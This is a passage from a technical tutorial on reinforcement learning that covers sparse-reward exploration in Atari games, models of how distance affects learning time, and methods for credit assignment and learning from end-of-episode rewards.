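Another way to measure novelty is by how badly a network predicts what comes next. But an agent that earns a bonus for prediction errors can get stuck watching random static, which it will never learn to predict. This is called the *noisy-TV problem*. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) avoids it by training the network to predict the output of a second network, which has fixed random weights, on the current screen. The same screen always produces the same output,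 so the error is high mainly on screens unlike those the predictor has seen.

Their method, RND, was the first to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. It often found 22 of the 24 rooms. A comparison agent that received a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen scored only 400, because it kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so the agent could never predict which room it would end up in.

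RND also used nearly 2 billion frames, about twenty times as many as Bellemare and colleagues' best run, so the new bonus doesn't account for the whole improvement. RND failed to plan over long periods. Finishing the first level requires saving two keys for the last two doors, even though opening easier doors brings an immediate reward, and RND rarely saved them.

*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a method that records promising places and returns to them before exploring further. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes two problems with earlier methods. In *detachment*, the agent loses track of a promising area, for example because the novelty bonus there has run out. In *derailment*, random actions stop the agent from getting back to that area. Go-Explore groups similar screens into cells, stores the best route to each, and returns to a cell directly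 by restoring a saved game. It then trains a policy on the best routes so that the agent can play without saved games.

These are the main scores, with an average human score of 4,753 for comparison:

| Year | Method | Score | Extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DQN | 0 | None |
| 2016 | Pseudo-counts | About 3,700; 6,600 in the best run | None |
| 2018 | RND | 8,152 | None |
| 2018 | Starts from a demonstration | 74,500 | Demonstration, saved games |
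| 2020 | Go-Explore | 43,791 | Saved games |
| 2020 | Go-Explore | 1,731,645 | Saved games, the player's position, room, level and keys |
| 2026 | Uncertainty-guided search | 196,312 | Saved games, a signal when the player dies |

The 2026 result comes from Mhammedi and Cohan, in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*. Their method runs groups of copies of the game with mostly random actions. When a copy dies, it restarts from the surviving copy with the highest score, with ties broken by novelty. The search failed when they removed the novelty measure. The search trains no policy, so they then trained one on the routes it found, as with Go-Explore. On Pitfall, an even harder game, the trained policy averaged 101,972 points out of a possible 112,000 or so.

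Progress is much slower without saved games. The strongest method without them in Mhammedi and Cohan's comparison scored about 16,000 on Pitfall. Lintunen and Machado tested agents on ten difficult Atari games, including one agent that learns reusable skills such as climbing down a ladder. All the agents struggled, and none that learned from a single continuous stream of play scored above zero on Pitfall. Hard-exploration games are therefore close to solved only for learners that can save and reload.

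### How distance and length affect learning time

In Atari games, a reward that takes more steps to reach is usually also harder to hit by chance. The moving-target model of Vastola and Rajan separates these two difficulties. The learner first sees information about the target, such as its velocity, and then chooses $M$ velocities in $D$ dimensions, which add up to an endpoint $x$. If the target ends at $f$, the return is

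$$G = g\left(\frac{\kappa}{2\pi}\right)^{D/2} e^{-\frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert x-f\rVert^2} \;-\; \text{a small cost for effort}.$$

The constant $g$ sets the size of the reward, and a larger $\kappa$ makes the target smaller. The reward has *spatial sparsity* because the learner must end within about $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$ of the target to earn much. It has *temporal sparsity* because most of the return depends on the endpoint, which depends on all the velocities together.

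For a target that always ends in the same place, and a learner whose average endpoint starts at a distance $d$ well outside it, the learning time is roughly proportional to

$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{\beta}\right)^{D/2}\frac{e^{\beta d^2/2}}{d^2}.$$

Here $1/\sqrt{\beta}$ is the effective size of the target, which includes the random spread of the learner's endpoints. Increasing the initial distance from three target sizes to six multiplies the learning time by more than 100,000. Each extra dimension adds another way to miss, so the time also grows exponentially with $D$. Close to the target, the learning time grows only with the logarithm of the distance.

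The number of steps had no such effect, either in the formula or in simulations in one and two dimensions. This is because Vastola and Rajan scale the initial policy so that the endpoint has the same spread however many steps there are. Adding steps then makes each step smaller without making a hit less likely. In the all-or-nothing task, by contrast, every extra step halves the chance of success. Their result suggests that length adds little difficulty when the pass rate stays the same, but in many real tasks the pass rate changes with length.

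The result is further limited because the model uses separate parameters for each step, assumes that actions do not affect the target, and has no sampling noise. The lack of noise matters a great deal when hits are rare. If one episode in a million hits the target, the average update is tiny but always points in the right direction. A real learner that gets no reward for a miss would go through about a million updates of zero, then one that reinforces every action in the successful episode, whether or not it helped.

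In the model, if the learner varies its endpoint widely while it is far from the target and less as it gets closer, the learning time grows with the cube of the initial distance instead of exponentially. Doubling a large distance then multiplies the time by about eight. But the calculation uses the distance and direction to the target, which a real learner does not know. Exploration can also widen without planning when the target's position varies a lot between episodes. Early in training, the learner's errors in predicting that position grow and spread its endpoints more widely, so it hits the target more often.

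### Ways to reach the first reward sooner

*Demonstrations and pre-training* increase the chance of each right choice before reward training begins. The first table shows that raising this chance from 0.5 to 0.9 on each of ten choices makes success common. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the language model GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. It won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns, with tools it had written itself and access to the game's source code. A random player would have almost no chance of winning. The model relied on knowledge instead of exploration, so its win is little evidence of how quickly an agent could learn the game from its score. This remedy fails when nobody can demonstrate a solution and the model has no related knowledge.

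*Starting near the goal* shortens the sequence the learner has to find by chance. Salimans and Chen placed their agent right in front of the key, so a single jump earned the reward. Once at least 20% of attempts did as well as the demonstration, they moved the starting point back a little. In the all-or-nothing task, this means making the first nine choices for the learner, then the first eight, and so on. If the learner remembers what it has learned, each stage takes about two episodes, so all ten choices take about 20 episodes instead of 1,024. In Salimans and Chen's analysis of a similar task, the total number of steps grew with the square of the sequence's length instead of exponentially.

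The method needs a route to the goal and an environment the designer can restart from points along that route. It can also produce a fragile policy. Salimans and Chen's agent scored 74,500 in normal play, but 10,000 when the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. The method worked much less well on Gravitar and Pitfall, perhaps because the agent has to recognize situations that are similar but not identical to those in the demonstration.

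A *curriculum* starts with easy tasks and makes them harder as the learner improves. It works if the easy tasks teach something that the hard ones require. A robot that practises in mazes whose exit is always on the left may learn only to turn left. *Self-play* provides an automatic curriculum for two-player games, because the opponent is an equally strong copy of the learner and loses often enough for the learner to earn rewards. Mhammedi and Cohan point out that exploration is much harder outside such games. Self-play can leave a weakness undiscovered if both copies share it.

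Novelty bonuses need no demonstration or opponent, but the new situations they reward may have nothing to do with the goal. In a robot task from Ecoffet and colleagues, an arm had to put an object on a particular shelf. PPO, a common policy-gradient method, found no reward in a billion frames. Adding a count-based bonus did not help, because the arm never learned to grasp reliably. Go-Explore found successful routes in a fiftieth as many frames, and policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials. With language models, nearly every long answer is new, so novelty alone does not distinguish a promising answer from nonsense.

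Researchers are still improving exploration bonuses. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) bases the bonus on improvement in the agent's predictions instead of on prediction error, so random static soon stops earning the agent a bonus. On Montezuma's Revenge, its agent made progress within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

*Hindsight experience replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) relabels failures as successes at another goal. Suppose a robot tries to push a puck to point A and the puck stops at point B instead. The attempt earns no reward for A, but it shows how to reach B, so the algorithm stores it a second time with B as the goal and a reward of 1. Because the policy receives the goal as an input, practice with many different endpoints can teach it to reach A.

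Relabelling works only if the learner's failures achieve other goals that resemble the intended one. If the robot never touches the puck, every relabelled goal is to leave it where it is. Relabelling also does not help with the all-or-nothing task, because a learner could practise producing any sequence it is given and still not know which one earns the reward.

### Problems that a language model never solves

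A pre-trained model can start with a useful pass rate on most problems and still fail every attempt on others. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that a model failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 mathematics training problems. GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, for the same reason that REINFORCE learns nothing.

A problem with a pass rate of 5% produces eight failures in a row about two times in three, so eight failures do not show that the pass rate is zero. With 95% confidence, eight failures rule out only pass rates above 31%, and 64 failures rule out those above 4.6%. Small samples can also make a method look better than it is. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) looks at eight problems chosen because one version of a model had solved each at least once in 16 attempts while two other versions had not. That version's success rate on them fell from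 9.4% with 16 attempts to 3.6% with 256.

*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) uses a stricter test, selecting problems that a model fails in all 64 attempts. Training on these alone with GRPO brought little or no improvement. The paper proposes a curriculum of the same problems in easier formats, on which the model succeeds more often. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) instead trains the model on demonstrations that combine expert solutions with the model's own reasoning, before reward training begins.

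A model can nonetheless learn to solve a problem on which it has never earned a reward, if it succeeds on related ones. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications for programs and tested it before and after reward training, with up to 256 attempts per problem. After training, the model solved 33 test problems that it had not solved before and failed only one that it had. Its initial pass rate on some of the 33 may have been very low instead of zero, since the gap between the starting and trained models was still shrinking as the number of attempts grew. The starting model already solved 85.7% of the test problems, so training on similar ones probably gave it plenty of successes to learn from. The model in *Cog-DRIFT* had almost no successes to learn from when it trained only on problems it always failed.

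### Signs that the learner never meets a reward

This failure shows up as a flat reward curve with no successes in the log. If the agent also receives a novelty bonus, the designer should plot the task's own reward separately, because exploration can raise the total even when the agent never succeeds.

Two simple errors can also produce a log with no successes. The program that calculates the reward may reject correct solutions, which the designer can check by giving it one. Attempts may also end too early. *POPE* (2026) warns that cutting off a language model's long answers can make easy problems look hard, so it allows each answer up to 32,000 tokens. If neither error is present, then after $n$ failures and no successes, the pass rate is probably below $3/n$. With 10,000 failures, the average wait for a success is probably more than 3,300 further attempts.

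## Working out which actions earned a reward that comes at the end

When a chess program wins a game, it has made about forty moves, and the result does not show which of them mattered. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, named this the credit assignment problem in 1961. He asked whether a machine that makes a million decisions in a game could give each one a millionth of the credit, and answered that this works only when the decisions are largely independent of one another.

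Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program contained a partial solution. According to Barto, Samuel made the program adjust its score for the current position toward the scores of the positions likely to follow, so it did not have to learn from final results alone. Richard Sutton, Barto's first doctoral student, took up the problem in his 1984 thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. "Temporal" here means that the problem is to determine which past actions deserve credit, rather than which of a network's parameters do.

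Pignatelli and colleagues define the task as learning an action's influence on an outcome from finite experience. One episode is rarely enough because, as Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpikeCredit*, many step-by-step explanations fit the same final reward. The methods below differ mainly in how they compare episodes and in what they assume about which actions matter.

### Crediting every action with the whole return

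REINFORCE gives every action in an episode the same credit, whether the action was good or bad, and only averaging over many episodes separates the good from the bad. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the resulting updates as unbiased but typically high in variance, meaning that they are correct on average but vary widely from one to the next.

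The total-score task shows how widely. The learner makes $H$ two-way choices by coin flip and then receives the share $R$ that were right. Let the policy have one adjustable number for each step, which sets the log-odds of the right choice there. The direction that makes the chosen option more likely is then $c_t - \tfrac12$, where $c_t$ is 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, and REINFORCE changes the number for step $t$ in proportion to

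$$g_t = R\left(c_t - \tfrac12\right).$$

The other choices are independent of $c_t$, so on average they contribute nothing. Only the choice's own share of the total remains:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_t] = \frac{1}{H}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[c_t\left(c_t - \tfrac12\right)\right] = \frac{1}{4H}.$$

This is the signal. In any single episode, however, $R$ is close to 1/2, so $g_t$ is about $+1/4$ after a right choice and $-1/4$ after a wrong one. With 100 choices, the learner is looking for a signal of 0.0025 in noise of 0.25. Averaging over $N$ episodes divides the noise by $\sqrt N$, so the noise falls to the size of the signal when

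$$\frac{1}{4\sqrt N} = \frac{1}{4H}, \qquad \text{that is, when } N = H^2.$$

Most of this noise comes from the 1/2 that a coin-flipper scores whatever it does at step $t$. Subtracting a *baseline* of 1/2 from the return removes it:

$$g_t = \left(R - \tfrac12\right)\left(c_t - \tfrac12\right).$$

Subtracting 1/2 from the score leaves the signal the same, because $c_t - \tfrac12$ averages zero and so does any constant multiple of it. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) states the general rule that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as it depends only on the state. The score typically differs from 1/2 by $1/(2\sqrt H)$, so the noise is now about $1/(4\sqrt H)$, and $H$ episodes are enough.

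| What each choice gets credit for | Signal | Noise in one episode | Episodes until they are equal | With 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total score | $1/(4H)$ | about $1/4$ | about $H^2$ | 10,000 |
| The total score minus a baseline | $1/(4H)$ | about $1/(4\sqrt H)$ | about $H$ | 100 |
| Its own reward minus a baseline | $1/(4H)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Even at equality, the average update for a given choice has about a 16% chance of having the wrong sign and making that choice worse. Using four times as many episodes reduces this chance to about 2%. These episode counts are for the policy gradient, and other methods may need fewer.

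In the last row, the learner receives $c_t/H$ after each choice and subtracts the average, $1/(2H)$. The update is then $(c_t - \tfrac12)^2/H$, which equals $1/(4H)$ whether the choice was right or wrong. To get this constant update, the learner needs both frequent rewards and the knowledge that a choice affects only its own reward. If it instead credits each choice with all the rewards that follow it, the first choice still gets credit for the whole total, with as much noise as before. A choice affects only its own reward in the total-score task, but not in chess, where losing a queen affects every later move.

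In the all-or-nothing task, by contrast, the difficulty is that success is rare. But a success means that all ten choices were right, so crediting them equally is correct.

### Passing predictions backwards

A value function often lets a learner judge an action before the episode ends. A chess player who loses a queen for nothing knows the move was bad without finishing the game.

The obvious way to train a value function is to wait for the final result and compare it with each prediction. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, instead assigns credit by the difference between successive predictions. After each step, the learner computes the *temporal-difference error* and moves its prediction part of the way towards the newer estimate:

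$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\, v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t), \qquad v(s_t) \leftarrow v(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t.$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the prediction moves. With no discounting or immediate reward, if a position valued at 0.6 leads to one valued at 0.2, the error is −0.4 and the earlier value falls.

One-step updates carry a terminal reward back slowly. Suppose every episode passes through the same ten states in order and earns a reward of 1 on leaving the tenth. All values start at 0, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. In the first episode, every error is 0 until the last step, which raises the value of state 10 to 1. In the second episode, state 9 leads to a state worth 1, so the value of state 9 also becomes 1. The value of 1 moves back one state per episode and reaches state 1 in the tenth episode.

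A noisy task needs a smaller learning rate, which slows this down further. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value of state 1 is about 0.001 after ten episodes and reaches 0.5 only after 19. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it takes nearly 100 episodes to reach 0.5. The order of the updates matters too. If the learner stores the first episode and updates its states from last to first with $\alpha = 1$, all ten values become 1 in a single pass.

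*Multi-step returns* make longer jumps. The learner adds up $n$ rewards before relying on its own prediction:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n v(s_{t+n}).$$

With $n = 3$, the first episode of the chain corrects the values of states 8, 9 and 10, the second corrects those of states 5, 6 and 7, and the fourth corrects that of state 1. With $n = 10$, one episode corrects the values of all the states.

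*Eligibility traces* blend all these lengths. Each state has a trace, a number that goes up by 1 when the learner visits the state and is then multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$ at every step, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Each temporal-difference error updates every state's value in proportion to its trace. In the chain with $\lambda = 0.9$, the first reward immediately raises the value of state 1 by $0.9^9$, or 0.39. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it raises it by only 0.002. $\lambda = 0$ gives the one-step method, and $\lambda = 1$ uses the full return.

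The price of speed is noise. If every step adds an independent random reward with variance $\sigma^2$, an $n$-step return has a variance of at least $n\sigma^2$. A shorter return avoids most of this but depends more on predictions that may be wrong. Modern policy-gradient methods often make the same compromise when they estimate an action's advantage:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

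Such methods descend from the *actor-critic* design, which Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson tested in 1983 on the task of balancing a pole. One component, the actor, learned what to do by trial and error. The other, the critic, learned to predict the penalty for letting the pole fall, which gave the actor feedback before the pole fell.

An accurate critic can remove all the noise from the total-score task, but only if the state shows how many choices have been right so far. A right choice then raises the predicted final score by $1/(2H)$ and a wrong one lowers it by the same amount, so the temporal-difference error carries the same information as a separate reward for each step. The learner still needs many episodes to train the critic.

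In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) built a task in which the first action determines whether the episode ends in a reward or a penalty, but the corridor states in between look the same either way. A learner that relies on its predictions inside the corridor predicts the average of the two outcomes there, so the first action appears to make no difference. Learning from the full return avoids this problem, but it worked less well once the researchers added random rewards along the corridor.

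Traces with $\lambda$ below 1 also give more credit to recent actions. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) calls this way of distributing credit naive. It is a reasonable default in a game where most mistakes have quick consequences, but in the corridor task only the first action matters.

### Discounting distant rewards

A discount factor below 1 also limits how far back credit reaches. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that comes 1,000 steps after an action is multiplied by $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, when it is added to that action's return. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it is multiplied by about 0.37.

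Designers accept this loss because discounting also reduces noise. Suppose each of 1,000 later steps adds an independent random reward with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the return is about 32 without discounting and about 7 with a discount factor of 0.99. If an action's effects all come within 50 steps, ignoring most of what happens later helps the learner.

When every episode has the same length and the only reward comes at the end, discounting multiplies all returns by the same factor and does not change which policy is best. But it does change how quickly the agent learns which action to take at each step. In an episode of 1,000 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, the first action gets about 0.00004 times as much credit as the last.

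Discounting can change the best policy when rewards come at different times. Suppose one route brings a reward of 1 after 10 steps and another brings 2 after 100. The second is better without discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first is worth 0.90 and the second 0.73, so the learner should take the smaller reward. The second route is better again when $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.992.

An agent can likewise learn to ignore something it will need later. Suppose the agent must give up an apple worth a reward of 1 to pick up a key, and the key opens a door worth 5 after 500 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the door is worth only 0.03 when the agent passes the key, so taking the apple gives the higher discounted return. No improvement in credit assignment would fix this, because the agent is correctly maximizing the return the designer chose.

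### Using the outcome to judge earlier actions

Harutyunyan and colleagues turn the usual question around. A value function predicts the outcome from an action, while their method, *hindsight credit assignment*, estimates how much more likely an action becomes once the outcome is known. (It is different from hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt with another goal.) They rewrite the value of action $a$ in state $s_t$ as

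$$q_\pi(s_t, a) = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid s_t, a] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{k>t} \gamma^{k-t}\, \frac{h(a \mid s_t, s_k)}{\pi(a \mid s_t)}\, r_k\right].$$

Here $h(a \mid s_t, s_k)$ is the probability that the policy took action $a$ in state $s_t$, given that it later reached state $s_k$. By Bayes' rule, the ratio $h/\pi$ equals the probability of reaching $s_k$ after action $a$ divided by the probability of reaching it under the policy as a whole. The ratio is above 1 if the action made reaching $s_k$ more likely, below 1 if it made reaching it less likely, and 1 if it made no difference.

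Suppose a robot turns left at the first junction in 20% of its attempts and right in the other 80%. It finds the exit in 10% of all attempts, and 60% of those successes began with a left turn. Dividing each turn's share of the successes by its share of all attempts gives $0.6/0.2 = 3$ for left and $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ for right. With a reward of 1 at the exit and no discounting, turning left has an expected reward of $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$ and turning right $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$.

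In this formula, a reward that doesn't depend on the action has a ratio of 1 for every alternative, so it cancels when the learner compares actions. A single episode can also update the values of actions the learner did not take. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the formula on a chain where each state offers a shortcut to the goal. When the policy rarely took the shortcut, ordinary estimates of the shortcut's advantage were poor, while the hindsight estimates stayed larger and more accurate.

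In the corridor task with random rewards, the version of the method that uses future states was the most robust. A second version, which conditions on the total return, performed about as well as an ordinary policy gradient with a baseline. This version has to model the random rewards, which is as hard as learning the values directly. The experiments used small tasks with 100 runs each and left open whether the method would work with large networks.

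#### What the outcome has to contain

The total-score task shows why the choice of outcome matters. Suppose the final state records which choices were right. In hindsight, the probability that choice $t$ was right is then 1 or 0, the ratio is 2 or 0, and the update is $R(c_t - \tfrac12)$. This is REINFORCE without a baseline, so the learner again needs about $H^2$ episodes. A detailed outcome makes every action look essential, because no other sequence of actions could have produced that record.

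The learner could instead condition only on the total. If 55 of 100 choices were right, each one was right with probability 0.55. The noise is then about $1/(4\sqrt H)$, the same as with a baseline. The learner also has to learn that an option it chooses half the time appears in 55% of the better episodes, and detecting a difference that small takes about 100 episodes. Hindsight therefore gives no advantage here. It helps when the outcome still shows an action's effect but leaves out most of what the other actions did.

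Estimating the ratio is difficult too. If the policy takes an irrelevant action 1% of the time and the learner mistakenly estimates $h$ at 5%, the action gets five times its proper credit. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) lists as open questions how to learn these probabilities from limited data and how to combine the method with a value baseline.

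In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid training a separate model of $h$. After a successful episode, they put the outcome into the language model's prompt and measure the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. They divide this by the average for all actions in the episode and add the result to the usual credit for success. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, their method raised the success rate on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 66.1% with GRPO to 73.8%. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, it raised the rate from 77.6% to 91.4%, and to 96.9% when they also spread credit over neighbouring steps.

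These large gains are weak evidence for the original formula, which divides by the policy's probability for the same action. Tan and colleagues instead divide by an average over different actions in different states, so a routine action that the model always takes can get a high score. Their method also draws on the language model's knowledge of shops and kitchens, which the reward does not contain. The results do show that a model's assessment of its own past actions can be useful feedback.

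A related approach uses the outcome to improve the baseline. Suppose a delivery van arrives late because of snow. If the learner can estimate how much delay the snow caused, it can subtract that part before judging the driver's choices. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* proposes baselines of this kind, called *future-conditional baselines*. The learner must not subtract anything that its action influenced. If the driver chose a mountain road where snow was likely, subtracting the whole delay would hide the mistake.

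### Experiments that isolate credit assignment

Most benchmark scores mix credit assignment with exploration, memory and other abilities. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced bsuite, a set of small diagnostic tests, to separate them. Two of the tests use an "umbrella problem", in which only the first decision matters, like deciding in the morning whether to take an umbrella. One test varies the length of the episode from 1 to 100 steps, and the other varies the number of distracting features in the observation over the same range. The agent has 1,000 episodes, and its score depends on how much reward it loses compared with the best policy.

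Such a task is harder to learn when episodes are longer. Suppose the first decision earns +1 or −1 at the end, and each of $M$ steps in between adds a random +1 or −1 that the agent cannot influence. If the agent decides by coin flip and credits the decision with the whole return, the signal is 1/2 and the random rewards add noise of $\sqrt M/2$. Averaging over about $M$ episodes reduces the noise to the size of the signal. The agent succeeds equally often in long and short episodes, so the extra difficulty doesn't come from exploration.

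DQN, one of the standard agents Osband and colleagues tested, did quite well on credit assignment overall. An actor-critic agent with a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step, typically did worse than DQN on everything except memory. The credit assignment category also includes tasks such as catching a falling block and balancing a pole, so we can't tell from these results how well either agent did on the umbrella tests alone.

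#### Remembering an event and crediting an action

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes remembering a distant event from crediting a distant action by defining a length for each. *Memory length* is how far back the agent has to look to choose well or to predict what comes next. *Credit assignment length* is how many steps of reward the agent has to add up before the best action has a higher total than the others. If a task's only reward comes at step $H$, a first action that affects that reward has a credit assignment length of $H$.

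"When Do Transformers Shine in RL?" uses two nearly identical mazes, each a long corridor that ends in a choice between two directions. In the passive version, the agent sees a sign at the start that shows which way to turn at the end. It has to remember the sign until then, so the memory length is the full episode. Any delay in walking down the corridor brings an immediate penalty, so the credit assignment length is 1. In the active version, the sign is one step to the left of the start. Going to read it earns no reward until the final turn, so the credit assignment length is also the full episode.

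Ni and colleagues trained agents on these mazes with a temporal-difference method, using either a transformer or an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. In the passive maze, the transformer agents succeeded even when they had to remember the sign for 1,500 steps, while the LSTM agents began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both kinds failed at 250 steps. Since the transformer agents had enough memory and their returns showed they were reaching the end of the corridor, Ni and colleagues conclude that credit assignment was the bottleneck.

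A second pair of tasks, with images as input, gave a similar result for credit assignment. In Key-to-Door, the agent picks up a key, collects apples for a while, and then needs the key to open a door. Both kinds of agent struggled when the delay reached 250 steps. Transformers helped at medium delays of around 100 steps, and adding layers helped only up to about that length.

The definition of credit assignment length leaves out a difficulty in the active maze. Reading the sign is useless until the agent has learned to turn in the direction it shows, and the agent can learn that only in episodes where it has read the sign. Going left to read the sign therefore has no advantage at first. The agent has to learn the two actions in the right order, which is harder than crediting an early action that always helps. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their definition also doesn't account for noise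 in the rewards, and they tested only fairly small transformers.

They also classified existing benchmarks and found that many tests meant for either memory or credit assignment require both. Key-to-Door is an example, because the observation may not show whether the agent has the key. The umbrella test with varying length is one of the few that require only credit assignment, because its memory length is 1 and its credit assignment length is the whole episode.

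#### Separating skill from luck

Li and colleagues used another small task to test whether a method can distinguish skill from luck. The first action leads to one of two branches. The last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0 on the skill branch, while a coin flip determines it on the luck branch. Of the methods they compared, only the ordinary advantage and their own method correctly gave zero credit to the last action on the luck branch.

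Li and colleagues object to the advantage for a different reason. If the agent acts at random, both branches have an expected reward of 1/2, so the first action has an advantage of zero. They argue that when the agent succeeds on the skill branch, the first action deserves some credit for making skill count. Their method replaces each subset of the actions with what a reference policy would have done and estimates how the outcome would have changed. An action's credit is its average contribution over all subsets, called its *Shapley value*. With a random reference policy, the first action in such a success gets a credit of 0.125 and the last gets 0.375, while their advantages are 0 and 0.5.

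But when the skill branch ends in failure, the first action's credit is −0.125. Successes and failures are equally common under a random policy, so the action's average credit is again zero. The method explains a single episode better than the advantage does, but it does not encourage the agent to choose the skill branch before the agent has learned what to do there.

Li and colleagues then give the agent these credits in place of its original rewards, a form of return redistribution. On the skill-and-luck task and a combination lock, the agent learned faster than agents using earlier methods, including hindsight credit assignment. Some of the earlier methods never learned the tasks. The agent did worse when the researchers removed either the new credits or a scheme for replaying important parts of episodes, so the credits alone do not account for the improvement. All the test environments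 were small enough to list every state in a table, and the method needs a way to simulate what would have happened after a different action.

### Recognizing a credit assignment problem

An agent with this problem succeeds sometimes during training, but its pass rate rises slowly. Runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines their chance events, can improve at very different rates. This is because a few early successes also reinforce the irrelevant actions that happened to accompany them, and those actions differ from run to run.

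A more direct test is to add steps in which no action has any effect and check that the starting pass rate stays the same. If learning then slows down a great deal, the training method is spreading credit to actions that did not affect the reward. The umbrella tests are a standard version of this, and Osband and colleagues suggest running such tests before an expensive experiment. An agent that fails them beyond 20 steps is unlikely to manage a task with delays of 200 steps.

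A designer can also measure the noise. The method is to split a batch of episodes into two halves, compute an update from each, and compare their directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and around 0 for unrelated ones. In the total-score task with a baseline and $N$ episodes in each half, the cosine is about

$$\frac{N}{N+H}.$$

With 100 choices and 10 episodes in each half, the cosine between the two updates is 0.09, so they are nearly perpendicular. With 900 episodes in each half, it is 0.9. If the cosine is near zero in a run that has regular successes, larger batches, a better baseline or a more accurate critic would probably help.

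To rule out a memory problem, the designer can repeat the comparison between the two mazes by showing the agent at the start what it would otherwise have to find. If the agent then uses the information correctly at the end, but never learns to look for it when it isn't shown, memory is not the obstacle. The designer can also check the discount factor first, since an agent trained with $\gamma = 0.99$ has almost no incentive to look for something that earns a reward 1,000 steps later.

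## What is lost when only the total is reported

In the total-score task, REINFORCE needs about $H^2$ episodes before its signal matches its noise, or about $H$ with a baseline. These figures describe only one family of training methods. To measure how much information any learner loses when reward comes only at the end, theorists compare how many episodes the best possible algorithm would need with and without a reward at every step.

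What is lost depends on what the terminal reward represents. In some tasks, every step earns a reward but the learner sees only the sum, as when a courier firm records the time for a whole round but not for each delivery. In others, the outcome is itself the goal and can't be split into contributions from separate steps, as when a safe opens only if every digit is right.

### Solving for the missing rewards

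When the terminal reward is a sum, a learner can often work out the parts. Suppose it makes three choices between A and B, and the reward is the exact number of right choices. AAA gets two right. BAA gets one right, so A is right at step 1. ABA gets all three right, so the learner now knows the right choice at every step.

In general, it is enough to run one starting episode and then one more for each step, with that step's choice changed, for a total of at most $H+1$ episodes. For 100 choices that is 101 episodes, whereas one would be enough if each choice had its own score. Cleverer plans need fewer, but a total with 101 possible values carries at most 6.7 bits, so no plan can reliably find 100 unknown choices in fewer than 16 episodes.

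The all-or-nothing task has no such shortcut, because a failed episode rules out only one of the $2^H$ combinations. With fifty choices, even a learner that never repeats a combination needs about 560 trillion episodes on average.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies an intermediate case, in which each episode is divided into $m$ equal segments and the learner gets feedback at the end of each one. This can help greatly with an all-or-nothing goal. If fifty binary choices are split into ten segments of five, and each segment is marked pass or fail, the learner can test a new combination in every segment during each episode. Each segment has only 32 combinations, so 32 episodes are enough, provided the episode continues after a failed segment.

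### Regression on noisy totals

Real totals are noisy, and a learner cannot always change one action and keep the rest fixed. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, handle both problems with least squares. They consider tasks with $S$ states and $A$ actions, where the agent sees which state-action pairs it visited and the sum of their rewards. If $n_k(s,a)$ counts the visits to a pair in episode $k$ and $R_k$ is the reported total, the estimated rewards are those that minimize

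$$\sum_k \Big(\sum_{s,a} n_k(s,a)\, r(s,a) - R_k\Big)^2,$$

plus a small penalty that keeps the estimates stable. Each episode supplies one noisy equation about $SA$ unknown numbers.

Efroni and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the total reward an agent loses over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy. Their algorithms have regret that grows with $\sqrt K$, so four times as many episodes halve the average loss per episode. When the agent must also learn how its actions change the state, the bound for their practical algorithm is

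$$S^2 A^{3/2} H^{3/2} \sqrt K,$$

up to constants and logarithms. Nothing in it is exponential in the horizon. By contrast, Efroni and colleagues note that REINFORCE, using the same totals, can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $H$ when exploration is hard. They conjecture that an exploration bonus would fix this.

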